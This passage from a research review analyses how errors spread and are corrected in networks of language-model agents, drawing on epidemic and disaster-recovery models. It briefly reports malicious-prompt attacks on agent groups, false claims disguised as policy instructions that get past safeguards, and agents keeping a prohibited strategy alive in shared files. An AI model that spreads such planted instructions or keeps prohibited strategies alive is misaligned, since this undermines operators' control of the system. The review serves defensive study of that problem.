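Niu, Shu and Zhao also ran 21,000 simulations, counting an outbreak whenever at least seven of the 32 agents repeated the claim. With an adoption chance of 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 5 percent of runs when each agent had 16 links and in 20 percent when each had 30. With an adoption chance of 2/3, the figures were 27 and 58 percent. So a reproduction number below 1 did not rule out an outbreak in such a small group, and many claims died out even when it was above 1.

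### When extra links stop mattering

Accuracy and containment conflict because each new link adds exposure. Suppose instead that every agent has a fixed message budget, enough for b exposures in total, and divides it equally among its recipients. An agent with 8 recipients gives each one b/8 exposures, and an agent with 30 gives each one b/30. An early case then causes an average of q × b new ones, regardless of the number of links.

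Niu, Shu and Zhao prove that this holds for any network in which every agent has at least one recipient and the same chance of adopting the claim. Each sender divides its budget among its recipients, so its shares add up to 1. The largest eigenvalue of a table of such shares is always 1, which makes the reproduction number q × b whether the network is sparse, dense or full of hubs.

The theorem covers only early growth. In simulations with the reproduction number held at 1.2, the chance of an outbreak still varied from 16 to 28 percent, depending on the number of links. The theorem also doesn't apply to a one-way chain, because the last agent has no agent to send to.

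Whether the theorem applies to a real group of agents depends on how they communicate. In a group chat, every member can read the whole message, so adding a member doesn't weaken it for the others. The theorem better describes agents that write to their colleagues separately and can send only a limited number of messages. Removing links from such a group might do little to slow an error at first, because each agent would send more messages over the remaining links.

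### The experiment with grok-4.3

Niu, Shu and Zhao tested the effect of adding links between six connected copies of grok-4.3, a language model from xAI. They used a ring with two links per agent, a denser network with four, and a complete network with five. Each of 36 invented tasks had two possible answers, and one agent started with the wrong one.

| Links per agent | Neighbours of the first agent that adopted the wrong answer, on average | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it |
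|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | One third |
| 4 | 1.333 | One third |
| 5 | 1.667 | One third |

More links led to more wrong answers because the first agent reached more neighbours, while each neighbour's chance of adopting the answer stayed the same. In 12 of the tasks, the researchers let the error spread until it stopped. It reached an average of 20 percent of the other agents in the ring and 33 percent in each of the two denser networks.

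All these numbers follow from the instructions given to the agents. The researchers gave each agent a private source and told it the source's reliability, which was 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90. They described every wrong report from another agent as 0.80 reliable. An agent that trusts the more reliable source will therefore accept the wrong answer if its own source is rated 0.74 or 0.78, answer "unsure" at 0.80, and keep the right answer at higher ratings. The model did this in all 420 decisions.

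Two of the six ratings lead an agent to adopt the error. The researchers rotated the ratings evenly among the positions, so one third of exposed neighbours adopted it. Multiplying one third by 2, 4 and 5 gives the averages in the table. A short program that compared two numbers would have produced the same results.

The experiment therefore tests whether the communication protocol works as designed. It doesn't show how often grok-4.3 would make a mistake or believe another agent's mistake, since real messages rarely come with an accurate reliability score. It also didn't measure whether extra links made the group more accurate, which is the other half of the trade-off. Niu, Shu and Zhao acknowledge both limitations.

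### Do moderately sparse groups do best?

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for the trade-off. The researchers had six GPT-3.5 agents answer general-knowledge questions. They first linked every pair of agents, then removed links at random until only a chain remained. They made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer on 500 that the group had answered wrongly.

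The planted wrong answers had up to 19 percent less effect on the final answer in the chain than in the fully linked group. The planted right answers had 10.5 percent more effect in the fully linked group than in the chain. Accuracy was highest in groups with more links than the chain but fewer than the fully linked group. The measure of effect divides each agent's influence by the square root of its number of links, so these percentages understate how much more often the final answer changed in groups with more links.

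None of the networks in this experiment had a loop, so all of them, from the chain to the densest, had a spectral radius of zero. The epidemic condition would therefore have given the same prediction for every network, even though the effects of errors clearly differed between them.

In a second set of tests with GPT-4o, moderate sparsity improved accuracy modestly. Average accuracy over six sets of tasks was 80.8 percent for a single agent, 82.2 percent for fully linked groups, 84.5 percent for chains and 85.3 percent for randomly linked groups. On one set of maths problems, the fully linked group scored 80.1 percent, lower than the single agent's 82.3 percent.

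Sparse groups aren't always safer, either. When the researchers gave one agent a malicious prompt, accuracy in chains and trees, the simplest sparse groups, fell by up to 11.8 percent. In a chain, every later agent depends on what the agent before it passes on, so a bad one can do a lot of damage despite having few links. Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around those that often make mistakes. They trained a program to choose links this way for each question, and its groups averaged 91.4 percent accuracy. But following this advice requires knowing which agents are reliable, and a map of the links doesn't show that.

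### Predicting a group's errors from single agents

The epidemic model gives every agent the same transmission rate. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how strongly each agent passes an error on. They ran the same question with and without a planted error and had another language model score, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs.

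Suppose an error changes the first agent's input by 0.8. If that agent and the next each pass on half of the change they receive, the final output changes by 0.2. The full method also tracks four kinds of error and adds up the changes when an agent reads the outputs of several others. If agents talk in rounds, the method treats each turn as a separate node, so a loop becomes a longer path that ends.

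They tested the method on six ways of organising agents, using three of Alibaba's Qwen models. It was good at ranking the experimental conditions by how much a planted error would change the final output. The rank correlation with the measured changes averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A simpler method that predicted the final change directly from the planted one, without measuring the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

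Predictions of the size of the change improved much less. The average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. Across ten subject areas, the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. The method could therefore help an operator decide which arrangement to worry about first, but an insurer would need better estimates of the damage. It also predicts how much an output changes, not how likely the answer is to be wrong.

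The scores may be somewhat biased because the researchers told the scoring model which errors they had planted, although they instructed it not to treat this information as evidence.

Yu and colleagues also compared contagion with a common cause. When they planted an error in one agent's input, average accuracy across the six arrangements fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model, but it fell by 16 to 27 points when they put the same error in the text that several agents shared. In one densely linked group, accuracy dropped from 38 to 8 percent.

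In these groups, a shared bad source did far more damage than one misled agent. This seems to conflict with the frameworks in which one agent's false claim spread to the whole group. But Xie and colleagues counted how many agents adopted a claim, while Yu and colleagues checked whether the final answer was right. When Yu and colleagues misled only one agent, the other agents that read the source text still had the correct version. Agents can probably resist a false claim much better when they have something to check it against.

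### Links and kinds of failure

The arrangement of agents may also affect which kinds of failure occur. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 851 records of agents working together, which other researchers had already labelled with 14 kinds of failure. In chains, agents more often withheld or ignored information. In groups with a central coordinator, more of the failures involved checking the work. Where agents shared a pool of messages, they more often departed from the task's requirements or acted inconsistently with their own reasoning.

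The association was far too strong to be chance, but the links between agents may not be the cause. All the chains in this set used the ChatDev framework, all the centrally coordinated groups used Magentic, and all the groups with a shared pool used MetaGPT. The frameworks also differ in their instructions and roles, either of which could explain the association.

A smaller set of 408 records avoids this problem by using one framework for every arrangement. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report broadly similar patterns in this set. However, they planted faults in most of those runs, so the records are weaker evidence about which failures occur naturally.

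They also tested whether a language model diagnoses failures better when it is told how the agents were linked and which failures were common in that arrangement. On the 851 records, a small model's score rose from 0.173 to 0.350, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On another set, which included different frameworks, it rose only from 0.304 to 0.321. Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from being told the usual failures of three particular frameworks.

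### Few agents, planted errors, fixed links

Most of the experiments that followed errors through live models used between three and six agents. In groups that small, one agent's decision can change the result by 17 to 33 percentage points, so formulas for large networks may be poor approximations. The studies with 1,000 or more agents gave them very simple choices, such as whether to share a post or which of two words to use, so there is little evidence yet about large groups doing real work. Several studies used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may be better at rejecting false claims.

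Researchers who plant an error know where it starts and can compare runs with and without it, which gives good evidence of cause and effect. But this method doesn't show how often each agent makes errors on its own. Suppose a manager agent's mistakes spread to ten times as many agents as a worker's, but workers make twenty times as many mistakes. Most of the bad output would then start with the workers, even though a single mistake by the manager would do more harm.

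The researchers also decided which agents could communicate. In some frameworks the agents or their manager chose who acted next, but none of these experiments let an agent open a new channel. Passaro and colleagues found that changing the links in their simulation could reverse the outcome. On fixed networks without large hubs, agents based on Llama always agreed on a single word, either "young" or "old". They never agreed when the simulation reshuffled the links before every conversation, even though each agent kept the same number of links.

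## Experiments on correcting errors in groups of agents

In the Houston model, a neighbourhood that recovers brings its neighbours closer to recovering. Correction would spread the same way if an agent that dropped a false claim led other agents to drop it. Most experiments have instead tested whether a check can keep an error from reaching the next agent.

### Checking messages on the way

Xie and colleagues found that a whole group of agents could come to accept one false claim, and they built a program to prevent this. The program sits between the agents, splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to its sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. It lets through claims that follow from the record and treats the rest as uncertain.

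The program has three settings for uncertain claims. The first, which uses the fewest resources, passes them on with a warning label. The second verifies only those from hubs, meaning agents that combine, summarise or decide on other agents' work. The third verifies all of them. On average, the false claim stayed out of the final product in 89 percent of runs with warning labels, 93 percent with hub-only verification and 94 percent with full verification.

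The number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) rose much faster. Each usable, uncontaminated result took about 21,200 tokens in the setting that used the fewest, 30,800 with hub-only verification and 57,600 with full verification. Checking only the hubs therefore seems to give four of the five extra points for about a quarter of the extra tokens. This is less clear in the results for each framework, which are averaged over three wordings of the false claim.

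| Framework | Uncertain claims only labelled | Uncertain claims from hubs verified | All uncertain claims verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | 93.6%, 16,500 tokens | 95.3%, 23,800 tokens | 98.3%, 51,500 tokens |
| AutoGen (shared conversation) | 98.3%, 30,700 tokens | 97.2%, 30,800 tokens | 99.7%, 79,500 tokens |
| LangGraph (star) | 76.4%, 14,500 tokens | 86.1%, 38,600 tokens | 84.7%, 38,800 tokens |

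In AutoGen, hub-only verification used no more tokens than labelling, so the program probably verified almost nothing. In LangGraph, it used as many tokens as verifying everything, so nearly all the uncertain claims probably came from the hub. Only MetaGPT shows a real difference between the hub checks and the remaining checks. The hub checks added 1.7 points for 7,300 tokens and the remaining checks added 3.1 points for 27,700, so the hub checks were about twice as effective per token. But Xie and colleagues didn't try checking the same number of randomly chosen agents, and the first few checks might help the most whichever agents are checked.

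Protection was also weaker in some cases than the averages indicate. In LangGraph, the setting that used the fewest resources kept the claim out in only 58 percent of runs when the claim was presented as an instruction, such as company policy.

Detecting false claims made little difference when the program could not also hold messages back. The final product was clean in 3 percent of runs, compared with 2 percent without any protection. Two other safeguards kept the false claim out in 79 and 76 percent of runs, but only 11 and 16 percent of runs produced a usable, clean result, so these safeguards often stopped the work along with the error.

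Xie and colleagues designed their safeguard to both lower the transmission rate and raise the recovery rate in an epidemic model. In the LangGraph group, the cheapest setting lowered the fitted transmission rate from 0.42 to 0.07, but the fitted recovery rate also fell, from 0.08 to 0. The AutoGen group showed the same pattern. When few agents adopt a claim, there is little evidence of how quickly they drop it, so the recovery rates of 0 may not be meaningful. Still, the safeguard seems to have worked mainly by keeping agents from adopting the claim, as a vaccine would, rather than by one agent's recovery helping the next to recover.

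### Does correction get harder with time?

Xie and colleagues argue that errors become harder to correct as agents build on them. When the researchers intervened at step 2, the agents had already produced an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds of work, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

These numbers measure the contaminated work produced before the intervention, so they would grow with delay even if agents were equally easy to correct at every step. An operator can use them to estimate how much work may need redoing, but they don't measure how strongly agents resist correction. To measure that, researchers could give the same agent the same correction at different steps and record how often the agent accepts it.

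### Chains in which later agents repair errors

Agents can also correct errors without an added check. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of agents write about ten subjects, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The design included chains of up to seven agents, but the reported results come from 250 chains of two and 250 of three.

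The researchers split each answer into claims and tracked the claims from one answer to the next. At the first handover, the next agent corrected 31.8 percent of the tracked claims, left 24.7 percent as wrong as before and made 8.9 percent worse. At the second handover, the next agent corrected 38.6 percent, left 17.9 percent as wrong as before and made 5.6 percent worse. The next agent softened or deleted most of the other claims.

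Deletion removes errors, but it can also remove useful facts. In the chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single agent that could look up information in documents was more accurate than the chain.

The drop in unsupported claims probably overstates how much the agents corrected. In the main runs, each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 seems to have always written first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. Some of the improvement may have come from ending with a model that makes fewer unsupported claims.

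A second set of runs, which tried the three models in all six orders, helps separate the two effects. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final scores were 0.326 and 0.338, compared with about 0.42 when it wrote first. The model therefore did better after reading other models' drafts, but this gain is only a little more than half the drop in the main runs.

Errors could also return after a good early answer. Chains that ended with Llama 3 scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those that began with it scored worse, at 0.304 and 0.326. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute one of the worse results to later rewriting. In the Houston model, by contrast, an area that recovers early stays recovered and keeps helping its neighbours recover, which is why an early start can matter so much.

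These agents corrected far more errors than the agents in Xie and colleagues' experiments on spread, probably because they could check claims about photosynthesis against what they already knew. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports negligible error correction among large models, which nearly always ended up agreeing. It suggests that larger models write more persuasive justifications, so other agents defer to them more readily. We therefore can't assume that a group of capable agents will correct its own errors.

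### What helps an agent accept a correction

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested several ways to help an agent that had received a wrong message. Telling the agent exactly where the error was helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help. The experiments used errors that were known in advance, so the results show what correction could achieve with a perfect detector.

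Removing the wrong message also helped, but removing a correct one did harm. On one set of problems, the first raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points and the second lowered it by about 20.7. Suppose a detector flags messages for removal, and a share p of the flagged messages are really wrong. Removing them improves accuracy on average only if

10.9p > 20.7(1 − p),

which means that p must be above about 66 percent. On another set, removing wrong messages gained only 1.7 points, and the detector would have had to be right about 94 percent of the time. An operator with a poor detector could do more damage by deleting messages than by leaving the errors alone.

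### Agents without links did worse

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that agents with no links between them were not the safest, which suggests that links do more than spread errors. They compared five ways of organising agents on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one arrangement, three agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In another, a coordinator assigned work to three agents and checked what they sent back.

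The separate agents succeeded on 37.0 percent of tasks and the coordinated ones on 46.3 percent. Agents that discussed the task with one another, without a coordinator, succeeded on 47.7 percent, and a single agent on 46.6 percent.

Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and coordinated agents 4.4 times. These factors estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced, and are not ratios of error rates. The separate agents failed 63.0 percent of the time and the coordinated agents 53.7 percent, a ratio of only about 1.2. The amplification factors did not predict success on their own once the analysis accounted for other features of the groups.

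*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theorem that helps interpret the larger number. Suppose n agents each do one part of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and any error spoils the result. The chance of failure is at most np, so the group can fail at most n times as often as one agent, or three times as often with three agents.

The separate agents couldn't read each other's work, so contagion can't explain why they did worst. Their arrangement had no step for noticing mistakes. The rate of one kind of error, losing track of facts established earlier, was 24.1 percent among separate agents, 11.2 percent among agents that held discussions and 8.3 percent among agents under a coordinator. Models in which only errors travel along links omit this kind of correction.

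The extra work may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues matched the total amount of reasoning text, but coordinated groups took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 11.4 for separate agents. The benefit also depended on the task. On financial analysis, coordinated groups succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.9 percent for single agents. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, coordinated groups succeeded 28.2 percent of the time, compared with 56.8 percent for single agents.

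### How a hub can spread errors and stop them

A coordinator reads every worker's output and sends instructions to every worker. If it spots a worker's mistake, it stops the mistake from spreading, but every worker may act on a mistake the coordinator makes. In Xie and colleagues' star-shaped groups, a false claim that started with the coordinator reached everyone, while one that started with a worker usually did not.

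Suppose three workers each independently make an error in 10 percent of runs. If nobody checks their work, the result contains at least one error 27 percent of the time. A coordinator that catches three quarters of the errors lowers this to about 7 percent. But if the coordinator also introduces its own uncaught errors in more than about 21 percent of runs, the group does worse than it would without a coordinator.

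Would it help, then, to put the best model at the hub? Kim and colleagues tried this on a set of web-search tasks. Within each company's models, a strong coordinator with weak workers did slightly worse than a weak coordinator with strong workers:

- 19 percent against 21 for OpenAI's models
- 37 against 42 for Anthropic's
- 18 against 23 for Google's

The comparison gives strong workers an advantage because each group has three workers and only one coordinator. Differences this small could also be partly due to chance. Even so, the comparison does not support the idea that improving the hub alone is enough.

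These experiments provide some evidence that hubs are good places to check messages. A hub that checks messages prevents failures instead of helping failed agents recover, so it is not a recovery multiplier. The experiments did not test whether correcting a mistaken hub makes its neighbours recover.

### How correction differs from a neighbourhood's recovery

Reopening a neighbourhood's shops and petrol stations after a disaster helps people nearby regardless of what they believe, but correcting one agent helps the others only if that agent sends them the correction and they accept it.

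| | Neighbourhood in the Houston model | Agent in a group |
|---|---|---|
| What helps its neighbours | Open shops and services | A message that corrects the error |
| What a neighbour needs in order to recover | Enough recovered neighbours | To receive the correction and accept it |
| Whether it can fail again | No | Yes, if it reads the false claim again |
| Whether it can restart from a clean state | No | Yes, if the operator saved one |

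Many groups of agents don't meet the first condition. An agent in a one-way chain can't send a correction back to the agent that misled it. It can correct the agents after it, but any that have already finished would need to run again.

Other models of recovery after Harvey include more of the ways a household depends on others. *Supporting Post-disaster Recovery with Agent-based Modeling in Multilayer Socio-physical Networks* (2023) covers homes and points of interest in five Texas counties. *Finding critical transitions of the post-disaster recovery* (2024) uses a post-storm survey to estimate how households influence one another and decide to return. For AI agents, the most useful equivalent estimate would be the chance that an agent accepts a correction, which an operator could measure by sending it the same correction many times.

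An operator can delete an agent's memory and restart it from a saved copy. The Houston model has no equivalent, because a flooded street can't be returned to its condition before the storm. Restarting may fail if the error survives elsewhere, as the invented contact list did in the AI Village's shared files. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a prohibited strategy can remain in text and shared files after the decision that introduced it, and then influence other agents.

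Where to start repairs may therefore depend little on centrality. Suppose the second agent in a chain of four makes a mistake. Restarting the fourth agent won't help, because it will read the third agent's contaminated work. The operator has to correct the second agent, then rerun the third and fourth. If the mistake came from a shared file, the operator has to correct the file first.

When clean copies are available and the work is short, an operator can restart the whole group at once and doesn't need a recovery multiplier. The order of correction matters more when people have to check each agent by hand, when a restart would destroy days of good work, or when there are too many agents to restart together.

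### Which agents to correct first

No published experiment seems to compare correcting central agents first with correcting randomly chosen ones. Niu, Shu and Zhao include correction in their model of errors between agents, but in their experiments they varied the number of links, not the choice of agents to correct.

We might expect correcting a hub to work well because it can pass the correction to many agents. Suppose a coordinator and five workers, each linked only to the coordinator, all believe a false claim. An agent that hears a correction accepts it half the time and, if so, passes it to every agent it is linked to. Correcting the coordinator then corrects an average of 2.5 workers. Correcting one worker instead corrects the coordinator half the time and, through it, half of the other four workers, for an average of 1.5 other agents. But the corrected coordinator also hears from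 five workers who still repeat the claim, and it may believe the claim again before they accept the correction.

An experiment could use about 30 agents with the same role, so that a hub has more links but no extra authority. Researchers would plant a false claim, wait until half the agents had adopted it, and save the state of the whole group. They would then run the group many times from that state, each time telling five mistaken agents exactly what was wrong. They would choose the five at random in some runs, by who had the most links in others, and in others with a search like the one that found the Houston multipliers.

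The main result would be how many of the other mistaken agents drop the claim, and how soon, compared with runs in which no agent receives a correction. Researchers should also count the correct claims that agents abandon, because a group that doubts everything would otherwise appear to have recovered. The five chosen agents should send the same total number of messages in every version, because hubs that send more messages could have more influence for that reason alone.

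Another version of the experiment would silence the five chosen agents instead of correcting them. If the other agents recovered just as well, the benefit would come from removing sources of the error, and there would be no evidence that the correction had spread.

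## Models in which the links change

In an epidemic model with a fixed topology, the table of who can infect whom stays the same throughout the event, so one number, the spectral radius, can determine whether a small outbreak grows. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which models how preferences spread among AI agents that act as evaluators, also relies on one constant table and one spectral radius.

A constant table also gives a single ranking of nodes for the whole event. In the six-node star, the centre's value in the fastest-growing pattern of infection is 2.24 times that of an outer node. If an outer node opened links to the other four outer nodes halfway through the event, it would become as important as the centre, but a ranking made at the start would not show this.

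Holme and Saramäki argue in *Temporal Networks* (2011) that a fixed map is good enough when the thing that spreads moves much faster than the links change. Data crosses the internet in seconds, for example, and few new connections appear in that time. When the links instead change much faster than an infection spreads, an average of the links works well, as Leitch, Alexander and Sengupta explain in *Toward epidemic thresholds on temporal networks* (2019). Agents may fit neither case, because an agent can sometimes open a new channel about as quickly as it can send a message.

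### The order of contacts

Suppose agent A has the wrong price for a part. A writes to B at 10:00, and B writes to C at 11:00, so the error can reach C. If B writes to C at 9:00 instead, the error can't reach C, because B has not yet heard from A. A map of the day's messages shows the same path from A through B to C in both cases.

Networks whose links switch on and off are called temporal networks. A failure can follow a path through a temporal network only if the links on that path become active in the right order. A map of every link used during the event gives an outer limit on the spread, because a failure can't travel along links to a node that the map doesn't connect to the source. But the map may connect the source to many nodes that the failure could never reach.

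Timing also affects whether an error grows. Suppose two large teams of agents take turns writing to each other. On the first day, each agent in team A writes to one agent in team B. On the second, each agent in B writes to one in A, and the teams keep alternating. A message from an agent with the error passes it on 80 percent of the time. Starting the day after it picks up the error, an agent has a 50 percent chance of dropping it at the end of each day.

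An agent that picks up the error always gets to write the next day. It has a 25 percent chance of still having the error on its next turn, two days later. It therefore sends an average of

1 + 0.25 + 0.25² + … = 1.33

messages containing the error, and causes 0.8 × 1.33 = 1.07 new cases, so the error grows.

If we averaged the links over time, every agent would send half a message a day. An agent keeps the error for two writing days on average, so it would send one message and cause only 0.8 new cases, and we would wrongly predict that the error will die out. *Temporal interactions facilitate endemicity in the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic model* (2016) found the same bias in two simulated networks, where infections persisted more easily than the averaged links implied.

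For more complicated patterns, Leitch and colleagues describe a method that divides the event into steps. Each step has its own table,

(1 − μ)I + βA,

where A is that step's table of links, β is the chance of transmission and μ is the chance of recovery. The first term keeps the infection that each node already has, and the second passes it along the links. Multiplying the tables in order gives the effect of the whole series, and a small outbreak grows if the spectral radius of the product is above 1.

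*Analytical computation of the epidemic threshold on temporal networks* (2014) checked this kind of calculation against simulations and found it accurate. But an operator needs a record of the links at each step, and one version of the method assumes that the recorded pattern repeats. Past records can't include channels that agents later open for the first time.

Bursts of contact also matter. If an agent accepts a claim only after hearing it several times and forgets old messages, five messages in an hour may persuade it when five in a month would not. Leitch and colleagues report that models that ignore bursts can considerably underestimate the risk to a population.

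### When healthy nodes avoid infected ones

In an adaptive network, nodes change their links in response to the failure. *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network* (Gross, Dommar D'Lima and Blasius, 2006) models people who avoid the sick. At each step, a healthy node catches the infection from each infected neighbour with probability p, and an infected node recovers with probability r. With probability w, a healthy node drops its link to an infected neighbour and links to a random healthy node instead.

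Without avoidance, an infected node with k neighbours stays infected for about 1/r steps and causes pk/r new cases. The infection can therefore invade if p is above r/k. In the paper's example, 100,000 nodes share a million links, so k is 20. With r = 0.002, the infection can invade if p is above 0.0001.

With avoidance, an infected node steadily loses its neighbours and has only k × exp(−wt) left after t steps. Adding these up over 1/r steps, and asking when the node causes exactly one new case, gives an invasion threshold of

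p = w / (k(1 − exp(−w/r))).

If w = 0.04, this is 0.002, or 20 times the threshold without avoidance.

Suppose p = 0.0015. An early case causes about 0.75 new ones, so a small outbreak dies out. But Gross and colleagues' equations for infected nodes and links have another stable solution at the same values. Setting their rates of change to zero gives

p = (r/s + ws) / (k − 1 + s),

where s is the share of nodes that are healthy. One solution for p = 0.0015 is s = 0.08, with 92 percent of the nodes infected. (A third steady state, with 34 percent infected, is unstable.)

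The infection can persist there because the healthy nodes have been linking to one another. A node that catches the infection now has about 28 healthy neighbours, compared with 20 at the start. That is just enough for the node to infect one of them before it recovers or they cut their links to it.

| Infection probability p, if w = 0.04 | A few new cases | An established infection |
|---|---|---|
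| Below about 0.0009 | Die out | Dies out |
| Between about 0.0009 and 0.002 | Die out | Persists |
| Above about 0.002 | Spread | Persists |

A system might therefore fail to recover from a large error even if it had recovered from many small ones. Once the error was established, lowering p from 0.0015 to 0.001 would not remove it. The operator would have to lower p below about 0.0009 or correct enough agents at once to return the group to the healthy state.

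Avoidance also makes lists of hubs go out of date. In the model, a node gains links while it stays healthy and loses them quickly once infected. At a high rewiring rate, the variance in the number of links per healthy node rose about a hundredfold as new hubs formed. Well-connected nodes also tended to link to one another, which Gross and colleagues warn makes targeted vaccination less effective. *Bursting endemic bubbles in an adaptive network* (2017), which studies a related model with delayed rewiring, notes that the starting network is only temporary.

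The details depend on the rewiring rule. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* reports similar overall behavior when healthy nodes reconnect to any node, infected or not, but Leitch and colleagues point out that the dense healthy group doesn't form in that case.

Avoidance requires a healthy node to recognise an infected one. An AI agent can usually tell that a provider is down, so it can switch to another. But an agent that can't tell a false claim from a true one has no reason to avoid agents that repeat the false one, and those agents may even look for more partners. If infected nodes in the example gained links at a rate of 0.002 per step instead of losing them, the same calculation would give 72 percent more new cases per infected node, and the infection would invade more easily than in a fixed network.

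### A message board for a thousand agents

Suppose 1,000 agents work in isolation. Their table of links contains only zeros, so its spectral radius is 0, and the epidemic model predicts no spread at any transmission rate. Then the agents start a message board, as agents in an OpenAI evaluation did in July 2026, and each agent reads all the others' posts.

Each agent can now pick up an error from 999 others, so the spectral radius is 999, by the same reasoning as for the six-node complete graph. With a recovery rate of 1, an outbreak grows if the transmission rate is above about 0.001. Measuring the transmission rate more carefully beforehand would not have helped, because the mistake was in the table of links.

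Few agents could read that much, though. Suppose each one reads posts by ten others. The spectral radius is at most the largest number of others that any agent reads, a limit that *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) derives for networks in general. It is at least the smallest such number, a result that *Contagion Networks* uses. Both numbers are 10 here, so the spectral radius is exactly 10, even with 10,000 agents on the board. If some agents read five others and some read 20, it would lie between 5 and 20.

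Early growth therefore depends on how much each agent reads, not on the number of agents. The message-budget theorem of Niu, Shu and Zhao gives a similar result when sending is limited. Leitch and colleagues describe another model, in which nodes contact others at random at each step and then drop those links. If every node becomes active with probability a and contacts m others, an outbreak grows when β is above μ/(2am), whatever the number of nodes.

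But the spectral radius doesn't show whose posts the agents read. Suppose the board pins posts by ten authors to the top, and everybody reads only those. The ten authors read one another, so the spectral radius is 9, nearly the same as before. A pinned author's mistake now reaches all 999 other agents, while a mistake by anyone else reaches nobody. The ten authors may be no different from the other agents, but pinning has made them hubs, so an operator should check their posts first.

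If an agent drops a false claim but leaves its post up, other agents can also pick up the claim from that post. The recovery rate should then be the rate at which such posts disappear, which may be much lower than the rate at which the agents themselves recover.

### How links change in AI deployments

Some AI agents choose which other agents they communicate with. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let 50 agents communicate through private messages, shared workspaces and a public feed. The agents had different personalities and no assigned goals. Almost all of them were in contact in the first hours, but after 65 hours the core of the network consisted of a few pairs. In an average hour, 56.5 percent of the pairs that had recently started talking stopped, and only 1.4 percent of the silent pairs resumed.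 A map of the network from the first hour would greatly overstate the number of routes an error could take later.

Agents' choices can also create unplanned hubs. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents saw each other's roles and models before proposing, accepting or refusing links. As the network grew, a few agents gained far more links than most. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) describes groups in which links form as agents' aims and trust in one another change.

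In other systems, software chooses the links. Liu and colleagues mention one system that selects which agents take part in each query and another that cuts redundant links to save tokens.

An orchestrator, an agent that divides up work, can add nodes as well as links. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a system that splits a task into parts and runs them at the same time. According to Kimi's announcement, the orchestrator can create up to 100 other agents as needed and direct them, without predefined roles. If these agents exchange messages only with the orchestrator, the network is a star, whose spectral radius is the square root of the number of outer nodes. Going from four outer agents to 100 during a single task would raise the spectral radius from 2 to 10.

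Dependency links can also change automatically. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, when a safety classifier detects possible misuse in a request, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and handles the rest of the conversation. Because both models come from Anthropic, this switch doesn't protect the user from a company-wide outage, but a switch to a backup at another provider would. In either case, the new model may respond differently to the same false message, so the transmission rate can change along with the link.

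Agents that write to shared memory don't need to choose a partner. Liu and colleagues list a shared pool of messages as one of four typical ways of connecting agents. A message in the pool links its author to every agent that later reads it, possibly including agents that didn't exist when the author wrote it.

### New ties after a disaster

Disasters also change links. Guan, Chen and Work (2016), in *Tracking the Evolution of Infrastructure Systems and Mass Responses*, studied replies between Twitter users in and around New York during Hurricane Sandy. From 28 October to 8 November 2012, people replied to one another less, but a larger share of the replies fell within close-knit groups. The pattern of subway use also changed for about eleven days. Guan and colleagues criticise infrastructure research for treating such networks as static.

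Some of the new ties help people recover. *A little help from your friends is key to natural disaster recovery* describes research on the New Jersey shore, where neighbourhood groups, churches and local agencies provided food, shelter and help with insurance claims after Sandy. Some of these ties existed before the storm, and people formed others quickly afterwards.

After a disaster, people may form new ties or use their existing ones more. Lu and Brelsford found in *Network structure and community evolution on Twitter* that, after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Japanese speakers on Twitter expanded the circle of people they interacted with much more than English speakers did. But Phan and Airoldi (2015) found in *A natural experiment of social network formation and dynamics* that students affected by a disaster interacted more with their friends without gaining more friends than other students.

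The Houston model can't represent either change. Liu and Mostafavi kept the same links between adjacent areas, and the same thresholds, throughout the recovery. Those links stand for help between neighbours, which could change even though the borders didn't. If volunteers from across town got an area running again, the model would have no link for them, so the area's recovery would wrongly appear to come from its neighbours.

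### Which results survive

General features of a network can be predictable even when individual links aren't. Alisch and colleagues ran their group of agents ten times from the same starting point, and 32 of 37 measures of the group's behaviour were stable across the runs. Some lasting pairs also formed again more often than expected by chance, but this result didn't clearly hold with other models or personalities. An operator could therefore use past runs to estimate how many partners agents usually have, but would need new runs after changing the model.

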